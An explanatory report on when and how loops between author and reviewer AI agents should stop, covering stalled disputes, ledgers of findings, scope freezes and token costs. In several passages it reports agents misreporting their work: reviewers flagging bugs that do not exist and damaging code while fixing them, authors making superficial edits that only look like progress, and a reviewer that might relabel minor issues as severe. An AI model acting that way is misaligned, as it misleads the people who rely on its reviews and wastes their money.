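# Stopping rules for disputes between author and reviewer AI agents

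## How author–reviewer loops work and why some do not end

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, one small piece, or token, at a time. A short word is usually one token and a long word several, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. Apart from its training, the model can use only its context, which is everything available to it as it writes, including instructions, files and the exchange so far. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can open files, run programs and change things over many steps without a person directing each one.

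AI agents make mistakes and are poor at finding their own, so many systems use one agent as the author and another as the reviewer. The author produces code or text, the reviewer raises objections, and the author revises. They repeat this until the reviewer has no objections left. Some loops never reach that point, so a loop needs stopping rules that determine when it ends and what happens to the work. Without them, it can keep running and spending money all night, and bad rules can release faulty work or discard good work.

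Splitting the work between agents can improve results, but adding a reviewer is not always enough. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compared six methods on 105 programming problems, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model solved 77% of the problems when it wrote the code in one go, and the same share when it criticised and revised its own code or when a separate reviewer was added. The best result, 87%, came from also adding a critic, an agent that challenges the reviewer's objections before the author acts on them. On 500 real bug reports, the same arrangement fixed 75.2%, against 71.6% for a single agent, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

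### One change, from draft to exit

Suppose an engineer asks an author agent to add a feature that lets an online shop's customers download their invoices. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and submits this draft as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the shared code.

A reviewer agent now reads the change, usually in its own context, and writes down its objections, each of which is called a finding. Suppose it finds that the code never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it, and that one function has a confusing name. The missing check is a blocking finding, meaning that somebody has to settle it before the change can be merged, but the confusing name is not. Products differ in who decides whether a finding blocks the merge. Anthropic's *Code Review* posts findings as comments on the relevant lines, with a severity tag,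 and leaves the decision to the customer's existing process. On Anthropic's own Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding agent, open findings do block the merge, as Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review*.

The author agent responds by adding the missing check and either renaming the function or replying that the name follows the project's conventions. One review followed by one response is a round. The reviewer then looks at the revised code. If no blocking finding remains open, the loop has converged and the change can merge. Otherwise, another round starts. A loop can also exit when it reaches a fixed limit, when a stall is detected, when the dispute goes to an outsider, or when an error occurs.

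An author–reviewer loop can run without a person present. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes an agent that picks up a reviewer's finding while the engineer is busy elsewhere and updates the pull request once before the engineer returns.

### "Until all agent reviewers are satisfied"

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which OpenAI published in February 2026, is the best-known account of such a loop. It describes a team that spent five months building an internal product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for further reviews, responds to the feedback, and repeats the process "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". People may review a change but don't have to. Single runs regularly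 last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

Having no open findings is a good description of success, but using it as a stopping rule does not guarantee that the loop ends. Programmers prove that an ordinary loop ends by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of items left on a list. The number of open findings is not such a quantity, because the author removes some in each round but the reviewer can add as many as it likes.

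When all reviewers must approve a change in the same round, adding reviewers makes the loop harder to finish, even when there is nothing left to fix. How much harder depends on how often each reviewer approves sound work. If a reviewer approves a sound change half the time and otherwise objects to something, a loop with one reviewer takes two rounds on average. With four such reviewers judging independently, the chance that all approve in a given round is 1 in 16, so the loop takes sixteen rounds on average. If each approves sound work 90% of the time, the average for four drops to about one and a half rounds. If even one reviewer never approves, because its instructions tell it to find problems and it always finds one, the loop never ends. Real reviewers are not independent, especially when they are copies of one model, so the sixteen-round figure is at the upper end.

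Qiu and Gill's rule is even stricter. Their reviewer and critic exchange views for up to five passes while the code stays unchanged. The loop accepts the work only if the two agree at the first exchange that it has no flaws. Otherwise, the author edits the code and a new review begins.

### Four ways of not ending

In a standoff, both agents keep repeating their positions. On the invoice feature, the reviewer objects that nothing limits how many files a customer can download per minute, and the author replies that the server in front of the application already does. In the next round, the reviewer files the same finding in slightly different words and the author posts the same reply. This can happen even when both agents are working correctly. If the server's settings are not in the reviewer's context, the reply is only an assertion, and repeating it gives the reviewer no more reason to accept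 it.

Agents can also be in a standoff while they still appear active. *AstroReview* (2025), which presents a system of agents that review and improve requests for telescope time, reports that the writing agent sometimes answered criticism with superficial edits that left the draft nearly unchanged, and that the reviewing agent sometimes repeated essentially the same comments.

In an alternation, the work flips back and forth between the same states. For example, the reviewer asks for an error message when an invoice is missing, and the author adds one. The reviewer then says the error breaks the account page and asks for an empty result instead. The author makes that change, and in the next review the reviewer asks for an error message again.

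Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a controlled run that ended without agreement. The author agent was asked to build a safer way to change an account's email address, in which the user confirms a password and a confirmation token goes to the old address. It built this correctly but left the old route in place, so anyone editing a user record could still change the address directly. The security reviewer reported this bypass as one blocking finding. The author then made the old route reject any request containing an email field, which broke other parts of the program that routinely sent the whole record back. Its repair for that problem reopened the bypass, and four reviewers now flagged it, with seven blocking findings between them. The run hit its limit after three rounds and about half an hour, with 37 findings unresolved, seven of them blocking.

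The reviewers in this run all agreed about the problem but worded the fix differently. One wanted the old route to *reject* email changes, another to *strip* the field from the request, and another to *ignore* it. Those are three slightly different programs, but the author received them as a flat list with no hint that they were alternatives. This is one run, and the company picked it because it failed. Still, a human developer would probably have asked which of the three was wanted, and the author in this loop had no one to ask.

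The reviewer can also raise a new objection each round. It might report a missing ownership check in the first round, a slow database query in the second, and a concern about invoices with Turkish characters in the third. The author fixes each one, but most of the code the reviewer objects to in later rounds was there from the start.

Some loops do not end partly because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each review can raise different objections from the many possible ones. Ahmed (2026), in *This Loop Keeps Finding Bugs My AI Swears Don't Exist*, gave one design to three separate Codex sessions with the same basic prompt. One session called the design clean, one found five gaps, and one found three issues that neither of the others had mentioned. *What if loops are the problem?*, an AI Tinkerers talk, describes a tool for limiting reviews. Its developer built the first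 version after an AI review reached its thirteenth pass and was still producing new reasons not to ship.

Some of those reasons are false. A September 2026 study called *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* found that models report bugs in code that has none and then damage the code while repairing it, according to Pipeline Mag's *The Repair Loop Has No Brakes* (2026). In one configuration the damage rate was 0.424 and the repair rate 0.041. (The magazine labels its article AI-generated, so the figures deserve a check against the study itself before anyone builds on them.)

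But many late findings are true. The developer who writes as paddo ran one large pull request with no limit on review rounds, and reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that every round found more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. paddo also counted 51 occasions on which a model from a different company reviewed a change that Anthropic's Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that held up on checking, though about a quarter of all second-model findings were wrong. These numbers are rough, because Claude did the checking and some of the code changed between the two reviews, but they are enough to show that late findings are not all noise.

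One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty review rounds in a single night, according to paddo and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team's process makes such long loops possible. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, several agents hunt for bugs in each change, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. Findings that survive the vote block the merge until somebody settles them, and if another agent does that, fatigue won't end the loop. paddo does not describe what the fifty rounds were about, so the case may belong to more than one of these patterns. InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Such a reviewer may never run out of findings, because a change may be forty lines long while the code around it can run to hundreds of thousands. The team's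 reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The team's review process may still be good overall. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that between June and September 2026 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. But a process that works well on nearly every change can still lack a way to end a dispute that doesn't settle on its own.

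In the remaining pattern, the author agent prolongs the loop by accepting every objection, because each change gives the reviewer new material. For example, the reviewer remarks that the invoice feature might one day have to handle credit notes, and the author adds support for them. The next review finds two faults in the credit-note code, and the repairs introduce a third.

In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* (2026), Lopopolo describes how this happened to his team. Each new version of a pull request triggered a review agent, which posted a comment, and the team's instructions required Codex to at least acknowledge the feedback and respond. At first the Codex instance that wrote the code was "willing to be bullied by the PR reviewer", and the two could fail to converge. To fix this, the team loosened the instructions on both sides. It told the reviewer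 to lean towards merging and to leave out anything less serious than priority 2, where priority 0 means that merging would wreck the code base. It let the author agent defer findings or argue against them. Lopopolo draws a comparison with human reviewers, who often leave a comment that would double the size of a change but mean it only as a note for the backlog, whereas an agent trained to follow instructions tends to treat the same comment as an order.

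Lopopolo gives no before-and-after figures, so the only evidence of how well the fix worked is one engineer's account. It also comes from a brand-new code base where a person still approved each release. But the diagnosis fits other evidence. In one of Qiu and Gill's test cases, agents had to add a single option to a function that writes tables. A lone agent did it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. When a reviewer and a critic were included, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related reading function separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as out of scope, the author wrote code to handle it, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

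Teaching agents to push back can also end a dispute too early. In another of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a concern that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave way, and the bug dropped out of the review. The loop converged quickly, but convergence means only that no blocking finding is open, and a finding can close because one agent gave way.

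### Deadlock and livelock

People who build these systems tend to call any loop that does not end a "deadlock". In computing, the word has a narrower meaning. Two programs are in deadlock when each is waiting for something the other holds, so neither can ever proceed. In a *livelock*, the programs keep acting but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis that draws on a standard operating-systems textbook, defines livelock as agents continually reacting to one another without reaching a stable or productive state. It treats oscillation, a recurring pattern that prevents progress, as a separate condition.

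Language-model agents can deadlock in the strict sense, where every agent holds one resource and waits for another. *DPBench* (2026) tested this by having groups of agents claim shared resources at the same time. With five agents and no communication, the deadlock rate across five models ranged from 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models are now several generations old. Three rounds of discussion before the agents committed themselves reduced the rate from 90% to zero.

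The agents in a review loop keep exchanging messages instead of waiting for a scarce resource. A standoff is a livelock because both agents keep writing and using tokens, though it resembles a deadlock in that neither gives way. An alternation is also a livelock. A steady supply of new findings is harder to classify. If each round removes a real bug, the loop is making progress even though it has no end in sight, but if the findings are spurious, it is a livelock.

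An author and reviewer can truly deadlock, but only if there is a fault in how they trigger each other. Suppose a review starts only when new code arrives, and the author agent answers a finding with a comment but no code. No new review starts, and the author waits indefinitely for a verdict. An alarm that goes off after ten minutes of silence would catch this, but it would not have gone off during any of the fifty rounds of the Claude Code pull request.

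### How often it happens

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used count. It sorted the failures in 1,642 traces, or complete logs of runs, from systems of several cooperating agents. Step repetition, where an agent redoes work it has already done, made up 15.7% of the failures. Not recognising the conditions for stopping made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%. The first two kinds, where agents went on too long, were together more than four times as common as stopping too early. These are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, so they don't measure how likely a given loop is to get stuck.

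These categories also transfer imperfectly to an author–reviewer pair. Repetition is not always a fault, and some of it seems to be part of exploring. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to agents carrying out investigations, found step repetition in 71% of the successful runs of one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and in 59% of its failed runs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as Cemri and colleagues define it, presupposes agents that share one process and does not arise when each agent keeps its own context, as many reviewers do. Separate contexts remove one cause of repetition, an agent losing track of a shared history, but two such agents can still repeat themselves to each other.

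None of these studies measures the share of author–reviewer loops that never converge, broken down by kind of work, which is the number an operator would want. The newer *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies the communication failures that emerge when agents deliberate over several rounds, including how errors spread and how agents recover from them or reach consensus. It looked only at runs that had already gone wrong, so its data cannot show how often runs fail. Contrast Security comes closest, reporting that most runs in its wider set of tests converge cleanly, but it gives no figure.

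## Recording objections so that a dispute can be closed

A program can end a loop on "no blocking finding is open" only if it can look up which findings are open, and that is hard to do in a chat transcript. Suppose the engineer settles the dispute over the missing limit on invoice downloads by checking the server settings and siding with the author. In a transcript, that ruling is one of forty messages. At the next review, the reviewer repeats the objection in different words, writing that the invoice page is open to bulk scraping. The loop counts this as a new finding because the wording is new, so the finding blocks the merge and the argument starts again.

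Some existing products have this fault. GitHub warns that its reviewing agent, Copilot, may repeat a comment on re-review even after somebody has resolved or downvoted it, and that Copilot does not see replies to its comments. Users of Bugbot, the code editor Cursor's reviewing agent, describe a similar problem in a forum thread, *Bugbot should filter out previously resolved/dismissed issues*. One user had replied to each false alarm in its own thread and still got versions of the same issue round after round. A Cursor employee explained that the duplicate check looks at whether a thread has been resolved or dismissed, so a plain reply might not count.

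The reverse fault, clearing an objection that hasn't been addressed, is worse because the loop can converge while the bug is still there. In *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, a user reports that Bugbot cleared an open finding after the author changed a different part of the code.

A model given the whole transcript can still misjudge which objections remain open. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,269 tasks built from real pull requests that had gone through several rounds of human review. Each model received the current code changes and the discussion so far, and had to list the defects and label each as new, open, resolved or reopened. The models were only modestly good at finding defects, and they had trouble labeling even the ones they found. They lost track of open defects, confused resolved ones with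 new ones, and got worse as the rounds went on.

Giving each objection a lasting identifier keeps repeats from being counted as new objections. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a chemistry project in which an agent from one company audits the work of an agent from another, and every audit report goes into a permanent store. Over 21 audits the auditor raised findings 39 times, but the identifiers showed only 23 distinct findings. Ten of these came up in more than one audit, and 20 had closed by the time of the count.

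### What a record holds

Ordinary code should keep the list of findings outside the conversation, with one record per finding. Each record needs an identifier that never changes and that the code never reuses. Deciding whether a newly worded objection repeats an earlier finding is harder than assigning identifiers. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking AI-written reviews of scientific papers, counts two objections as the same only if they allege the same failure and the same thing would settle both. A missing proof and a missing analysis are therefore two findings, even if both concern one theorem. If the matching is too strict, a rejected objection comes back under a new number, and if it is too loose, a real bug is recorded under a finding that is already closed and gets missed.

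The claim should therefore name one failure and the condition that would settle the dispute. For the download objection, that could be a test in which the sixty-first request within a minute fails. Contrast Security's reviewers were concerned about one failure but asked for three repairs. The author would have had one target if a single record had required that no request through the old route change the email address and that existing callers keep working.

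The next part of the record is the evidence for and against the objection. Zhang and colleagues store the strongest support and the strongest counterevidence side by side. Anthropic's documentation for Code Review suggests requiring a file and line number for any claim about how the code behaves, so that a reviewer can't infer a bug from a function's name. Dong and Chen's chemistry project goes further and attaches a command that anyone can paste in to reproduce the problem.

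Severity decides whether a finding can hold up the merge, so it is the field the agents have most reason to dispute. Anthropic's reviewer uses three tags: Important for a bug that should be fixed before merging, Nit for a minor issue, and Pre-existing for a bug that the change did not introduce. Copilot's comments are marked High, Medium or Low, according to GitHub (2026). Dong and Chen's protocol allows only two levels, blocking and advisory, because they think every extra level encourages the agents to haggle, though their own chemistry project uses four, which they call a live experiment. Fine gradations may be unreliable. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, compared how raters classified a sample of 18 defects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 on the kind of defect but only 0.46 on its severity.

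The last two fields are the state and the list of who may change it. A workable set of moves for the invoice feature would look like this:

| Move | Who may make it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| New to open | Reviewer | A claim, a location and evidence, and no match among earlier findings |
| Open to fixed | Reviewer or a test, never the author | A check of the revised code itself |
| Open to rejected | Someone other than the author | A written reason |
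| Open to deferred | Someone other than the author | A note of what is missing and who can supply it |
| Fixed to reopened | Reviewer | Evidence that a later edit undid the repair |
| Rejected to open | A person | Evidence that was not there before |

Rejected findings have to stay in the record so that the code can match them against objections that are raised again. Zhang and colleagues remove refuted and merged objections from the visible list but keep them in a history that nobody can edit.

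Designers disagree most about who may reject an objection. Under the voting protocol in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an objection must name a concrete, checkable issue, and it closes only if the objecting agent withdraws it or acknowledges the rebuttal. That gives every reviewer a veto, so a stubborn one can still cause a deadlock. Dong and Chen don't let the author agent dispute findings, because it might persuade the auditor to back down, as Qiu and Gill's critic did after a confident reply. Instead, a person gives the grounds for disputing a finding. The finding then goes back once to the auditor, which either withdraws it with a logged reason or upholds it.

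In Anthropic's product, replying to a finding does not affect the reviewer. The author fixes the code, and the next review closes the thread if the issue is gone. Copilot users can close a comment as Addressed, Won't fix or Incorrect. GitHub (2026) added these options in August and describes them as feedback for its product team. They are the right distinctions, but they can prevent the same argument from recurring only if the reviewer reads them during the next review. How much the author must show before a finding may be rejected depends on who has the burden of proof.

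### PaperJury's ledger and trial

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, June 2026) applies most of this to draft computer-science papers. Ordinary code keeps the list of issues (the "ledger"), routes each issue, applies the edits and decides when to stop. The models only read, judge and write.

Before any model sees the paper, the code divides it into passages with fixed addresses. Reviewers, three by default, then read the whole paper once and raise issues tied to those passages, and the code merges duplicates into the ledger. Each issue therefore keeps its identity even when the models working on it change. The system handles minor issues with less computation and sends serious, contestable ones to a trial. There, one agent defends the paper using its full text, while a jury of agents sees only the evidence around the disputed passage. The code counts the votes and can call a larger panel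 if the jurors disagree too much.

A trial ends in one of three verdicts: *invalid-drop*, *valid-fixable* or *author-required*. Only a valid-fixable issue leads to an edit. The author-required verdict exists because many correct complaints call for a new experiment, which the software cannot run. A loop that can only fix or ignore complaints cannot resolve these, because the author agent can't satisfy them and the reviewer is right to keep raising them.

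Wang and colleagues tested PaperJury on twelve papers and compared it with alternatives, including a loop in which a model judged the issues and decided when to stop. PaperJury's list of major issues matched the experts' list better, scoring 0.656 against the loop's 0.519 on a measure that accounts for both missed and spurious issues. Experts who did not know the systems' verdicts agreed with 88.7% of PaperJury's and 68.1% of the loop's. Four of PaperJury's 161 edits damaged the paper in some way, compared with 19 of the loop's 172.

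The evidence that the ledger makes loops end is weaker. PaperJury took 3.08 rounds on average and never reached its limit of five, while the model-judged loop took 3.33 and reached the limit on two of the twelve papers, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller test on six papers, removing the trial reduced agreement with the experts' verdicts by about 15 percentage points, but the loop still ended in 3.17 rounds on average and never reached the limit. The trial made the closings more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have caused them.

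PaperJury still closed some issues wrongly. The experts re-examined 43 issues that it had dropped as invalid, could not judge four, and disagreed with five of the other 39 dismissals, or about one in eight. Most of those five issues were real problems that the system could have fixed. A ledger that records rejections will also keep the wrong ones.

### FilingLoop's three states

Before a company sells shares to the American public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission read its filing and send numbered comments, which the company's lawyers answer one by one. *FilingLoop* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilt 380 of these reviews from 96 companies, with one agent as the reviewer and another as the company's lawyer.

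Each comment has an identifier, a request, a source document and a quotation from it. Code checks that the quotation occurs in the source and rejects an identifier already used in the case. The author agent must answer every active comment by revising the filing, explaining why no change is needed, asking the company for information, or declining. It submits edits separately from its replies, so a reply that announces a revision does not change the filing. An edit takes effect only if the code finds the passage to be replaced in exactly one place.

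The reviewer then marks each comment *resolved*, *unresolved* or *awaiting company information*, with a reason. The reviewer may use the last status only if every outstanding part of the comment depends on unavailable facts. If the author could do any part of it now, the comment stays unresolved, so that a missing figure doesn't excuse the author from making other corrections. A comment awaiting information no longer keeps the loop going, but it stays in the case record as unfinished. The loop ends when neither agent can act on anything that remains, or after three exchanges.

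FilingLoop has no trial. If the author declines a comment and the reviewer disagrees, the comment stays unresolved until the exchanges run out.

In the better of two versions, which learned general procedures from earlier cases, 379 of 380 runs (99.74%) ended, but only 19 tasks (5.00%) met every requirement that the real regulators had raised. This version met 27.96% of individual requirements and fully resolved 20.75% of comments, compared with 24.28% and 16.90% for the version that did not learn. Both versions kept the same records, so the gain does not show how much the records helped.

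The better version left 4,394 requirements unmet, and the reviewer had never raised 3,851 of them. When the reviewer did raise a requirement, the author met it about three times in four. A well-kept list can show that no recorded objection remains open, but in this test the filing was still very far from finished at that point.

### Why a fixed list ends the loop

Recording findings makes it possible to prove that a review loop ends. Suppose the first review lists *n* blocking findings, nobody adds to the list, every round closes at least one finding, and no closed finding reopens. A finding is closed when it is fixed, rejected or deferred. After *r* rounds, at most *n* − *r* findings are open, so the loop ends by round *n*. Under the ordinary rule, "until the reviewer is satisfied", no quantity is guaranteed to shrink in this way.

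Each condition needs a rule to enforce it. A standoff breaks the requirement that every round closes something, which is why Dong and Chen let a disputed finding go back only once and why PaperJury holds a trial. An alternation breaks the ban on reopening. A strict ban is risky because a later edit can undo a repair, but the loop still ends if each finding may reopen once. With *n* findings, there are then at most 2*n* closings, so the loop ends within 2*n* rounds.

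Ordinary review loops routinely break the ban on additions. Suppose the first review of the invoice feature raises five blocking findings: a missing ownership check, no download limit, a slow database query, a missing error message and file names that break on Turkish characters. The author fixes two in the first round, and one finding closes in each later round. In the last two columns, the reviewer can also add findings from the second review on.

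| Round | Findings closed | Open afterwards, fixed list | Findings added by the reviewer | Open afterwards, growing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | loop has ended | 1 | 4 |

With the fixed list, the loop ends in round four, one round earlier than guaranteed. With the growing list, the author has closed six findings by round five, more than the first review raised, but four are still open. The number of open findings stays at four as long as the reviewer adds one new finding per round. Even if the author fixed everything in every round, the loop could end only after a review that added nothing.

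### Freezing the scope

The direct remedy is to freeze the list of findings after the first review, so that later reviews only check whether those findings are settled. The tool in the AI Tinkerers talk instead freezes the set of behaviours that the change must show. It attaches test evidence to each behaviour and allows one full review, one check of the repairs and, if necessary, one pass to decide whether to ship.

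Dong and Chen freeze the standards during a cycle so that the auditor cannot make them stricter between rounds while the author is trying to meet them. This is weaker than freezing the list of objections, since the auditor can still find another breach of an existing standard. Their protocol also stops after three rounds.

Anthropic's documentation offers a softer version, as instructions that a team can put in the file its reviewer reads. One is to "suppress new nits and post Important findings only" after the first review, to keep a one-line fix from going to a seventh round over style alone. Another limits each review to five nits plus a count of the rest, because people can polish prose and configuration files forever. Nits by definition don't block a merge, but the rules still matter when the author agent treats every comment as an order, as Lopopolo's did.

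These rules remove most of the noise, but they don't fully restore the proof that the loop ends, because new Important findings can still arrive in any round. If the loop accepts at most *m* of these late findings in total, it ends within *n* + *m* rounds, where *n* is the number of original findings. With five original findings and two late ones, the limit is seven rounds. If late findings are unlimited, only a cap on rounds guarantees an end. Because the rules are only instructions to a model, a reviewer told to report only Important findings can start labeling its nits Important, and raters agree so poorly on severity that it would be hard to prove the label wrong. It is safer to have code count the late findings.

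### What the freeze shuts out

Suppose the reviewer notices in round three that an invoice link still works after the customer has logged out. The first review missed this defect, and under a strict freeze on new objections it would ship.

How often this would happen depends on how good the first review is. Calboreanu had agents audit the eight instruction files, about 7,150 lines, that govern a production system of seven agents. Nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. A freeze after the first round would have excluded 36 of the 51. This is probably close to a worst case, because the early rounds examined files one at a time and only later rounds compared them, and the pattern suggests that some repairs caused new defects. Still, the third round found more defects than the second, so a falling count doesn't prove that the remaining defects are trivial. Calboreanu stopped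 at the first clean round but recommends waiting for two in a row, which, unlike a freeze, would keep the review open to new findings for longer.

Other results favour stopping early. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that a second review round did worse than stopping after one, whatever extra information the reviewer received. It attributes this to the pressure a repeat review creates to report new findings when the work has none left to find. It recommends using any spare computing for independent reviews in parallel.

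Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to how the later rounds should be used. On 271 papers, a reviewing system left at least one major unjustified objection in 15.5% of its reviews and missed a major issue in 14.4%. When it was given about three times as much computing to keep searching, it missed major issues slightly less often (13.7%) but left unjustified objections more often (17.3%). Zhang, Li and colleagues' own system used the same amount of computing to check the existing objections against the evidence before searching for more. It left unjustified objections in 8.1% of reviews and missed major issues in 12.5%. Models did the grading, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap in unjustified objections is too wide to dismiss.

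This evidence supports a broad first review by several reviewers, preferably models from different companies, followed by rounds that mostly settle the objections already on the list. Calboreanu's small replication is consistent with this. Reviewers from four companies together found all five defects planted in a 114-line set of test files.

The freeze needs an exception for code that the author has changed since the last review, because the first review could not have covered it. In Contrast Security's run, the author's repair broke other parts of the program, and a strict freeze would have let that through. Other late findings can be recorded as deferred and become follow-up tasks. That is acceptable for a slow query, but the invoice link exposes customers' data from the merge until someone does the follow-up. Severe findings therefore need to be exempt from the freeze too, even though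 the loop can then no longer be proven to end.

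## Setting limits on rounds, tokens and time

Because a freeze must exclude severe findings and newly changed code, a loop also needs a cap, which is a fixed limit on rounds, tokens, money or time that ends the loop regardless of its state or the reviewer's findings. To set a sensible cap, an operator needs to know how many tokens and how much time and money a round uses, and what it is likely to achieve.

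### What a round costs

The bill grows faster than the number of rounds because a model keeps nothing between calls. Each time an agent takes its turn, the program that runs it sends the model the whole context again, and the provider charges for all of it. Suppose that both agents start with a fixed context of B tokens, holding instructions and code, and that each round adds m tokens of findings, replies and edits to a history that both reread. In round 1 each agent reads B tokens, in round 2 it reads B + m, and in round i it reads B + (i − 1)m. Over n rounds, the two agents together read

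2nB + 2m(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = 2nB + m·n(n − 1)

tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the rounds, and the second grows roughly with their square.

With illustrative values of B = 30,000 and m = 5,000, three rounds use 210,000 input tokens, ten use 1.05 million and fifty use 15.25 million. Fifty rounds are about 17 times as many as three but use about 73 times as many tokens. Doubling the budget from one million to two million tokens therefore raises the number of rounds it covers only from nine to fifteen.

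Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper because the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. Summarising replaces the history with a short account of it. With fresh contexts, each agent starts every round with only the fixed context. The table compares these methods using the same B and m. The figures are based on a cached token costing a tenth of a new one and a summary of 5,000 tokens, and they leave out the cost of writing the summary. All figures are in full-price input tokens or their equivalent.

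| Rounds | Whole history | Whole history, cached | Summary | Fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210,000 | 93,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 1,050,000 | 240,000 | 690,000 | 600,000 |
| 50 | 15,250,000 | 2,020,000 | 3,490,000 | 3,000,000 |

Caching reduces the squared term but doesn't remove it. With these numbers, caching stays cheaper than summarising until round 110. A real loop would save less than the table shows, because the author's edits change the code in the context and the model must reprocess everything after the first changed token. Providers also keep cached text only for a limited time.

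However, the formula counts one model call per agent per round, and real agents make many, rereading their context after each file they open. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), agents using three models reviewed and repaired 465 pull requests, and the models read 82% to 93% of their input from a cache. Cached tokens still cost money, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that they were the largest part of the bill in coding tasks, even though an output token cost about 80 times as much.

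Shortening the history also affects the quality of the review. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a second reviewer with no record of the first review scored 0.263 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious findings. One that received the first reviewer's questions and the author's answers scored 0.303. But the raw conversation can distract a reviewer. In one pilot run, three of the four new findings criticised the author's answers instead of the document. The paper suggests giving the reviewer a structured summary of earlier findings, though it did not test this. The list of findings that the loop already keeps would serve as that summary. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes a similar arrangement for the author agent, which starts each turn with a fresh context and reads the plan, past decisions and objections from files.

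Anthropic's Code Review product costs an average of 15 to 25 dollars and takes an average of 20 minutes per review, according to the company's documentation as of August 2026. A team can have it review a pull request once or after every push, which multiplies the cost by the number of pushes. At those averages, three reviews cost 45 to 75 dollars and take an hour, while fifty cost 750 to 1,250 dollars and take nearly 17 hours. These totals exclude the author agent's work, and the price of a review varies with the size of the change and the number of issues to verify.

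Review takes most of the tokens in the agent teams that researchers have measured. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a software company, on 30 small programming tasks with GPT-5. The dialogue between programmer and reviewer used 59.4% of the tokens on average, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6%. In the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, four reviewing agents used about 85% of the tokens and a fifth, which made the repairs, used the rest. Those figures exclude the tokens used to write the original change, and each change went through only one pass of review and repair.

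The same study shows why a cap on rounds is not enough. Partway through, the researchers discovered that some of the agents' tools could return results of any length, the largest being 11.3 million characters. One reviewing agent that read such results used 1.8 million input tokens in a single session, at least a hundred times the normal amount. A loop therefore also needs a cap on total tokens, and each tool needs a limit on the length of its results.

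The right token cap depends on the code. A typical change to well-kept code took 22% to 35% fewer tokens to review and repair than a change of the same size to poorly kept code, mostly, it seems, because the agents had shorter files to read. A cap that suits a project with short files could cut off legitimate reviews in one with files of thousands of lines. The right cap also depends on the task. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that early runs of SWE-Marathon, a set of long software tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, with some using far more.

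### When every reviewer has to approve

Because a rule that all reviewers must approve lengthens the loop, a cap on rounds will sometimes stop it when there is nothing wrong with the work. Let *f* be the probability that a reviewer wrongly blocks a sound change, and *k* the number of reviewers. If they judge independently, all of them approve in a given round with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance that the loop is still open after *r* rounds is then (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*)^*r*. For four reviewers this gives:

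| Chance that one reviewer wrongly blocks | All four approve in a given round | Still open after 3 rounds | Still open after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 24% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 6% | 82% | 72% |

If a single reviewer wrongly blocks sound changes 30% of the time, about 3% of them would still be open after three rounds. With four such reviewers, getting below 5% would take eleven rounds.

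The data from Gullstrand Heander and colleagues allow a rough estimate of *f*. People had already merged every pull request in the sample, yet the four reviewing agents left only 6% to 19% of them without any comment, depending on the model. If all the merged work was sound and every comment blocked, each reviewer's *f* would be between about a third and a half, and 54% to 82% of the loops would still be open after three rounds. Both assumptions make these figures too high, because some merged changes contain bugs and many comments are minor. But a rule that lets any comment block the merge would still keep a lot of acceptable work from finishing.

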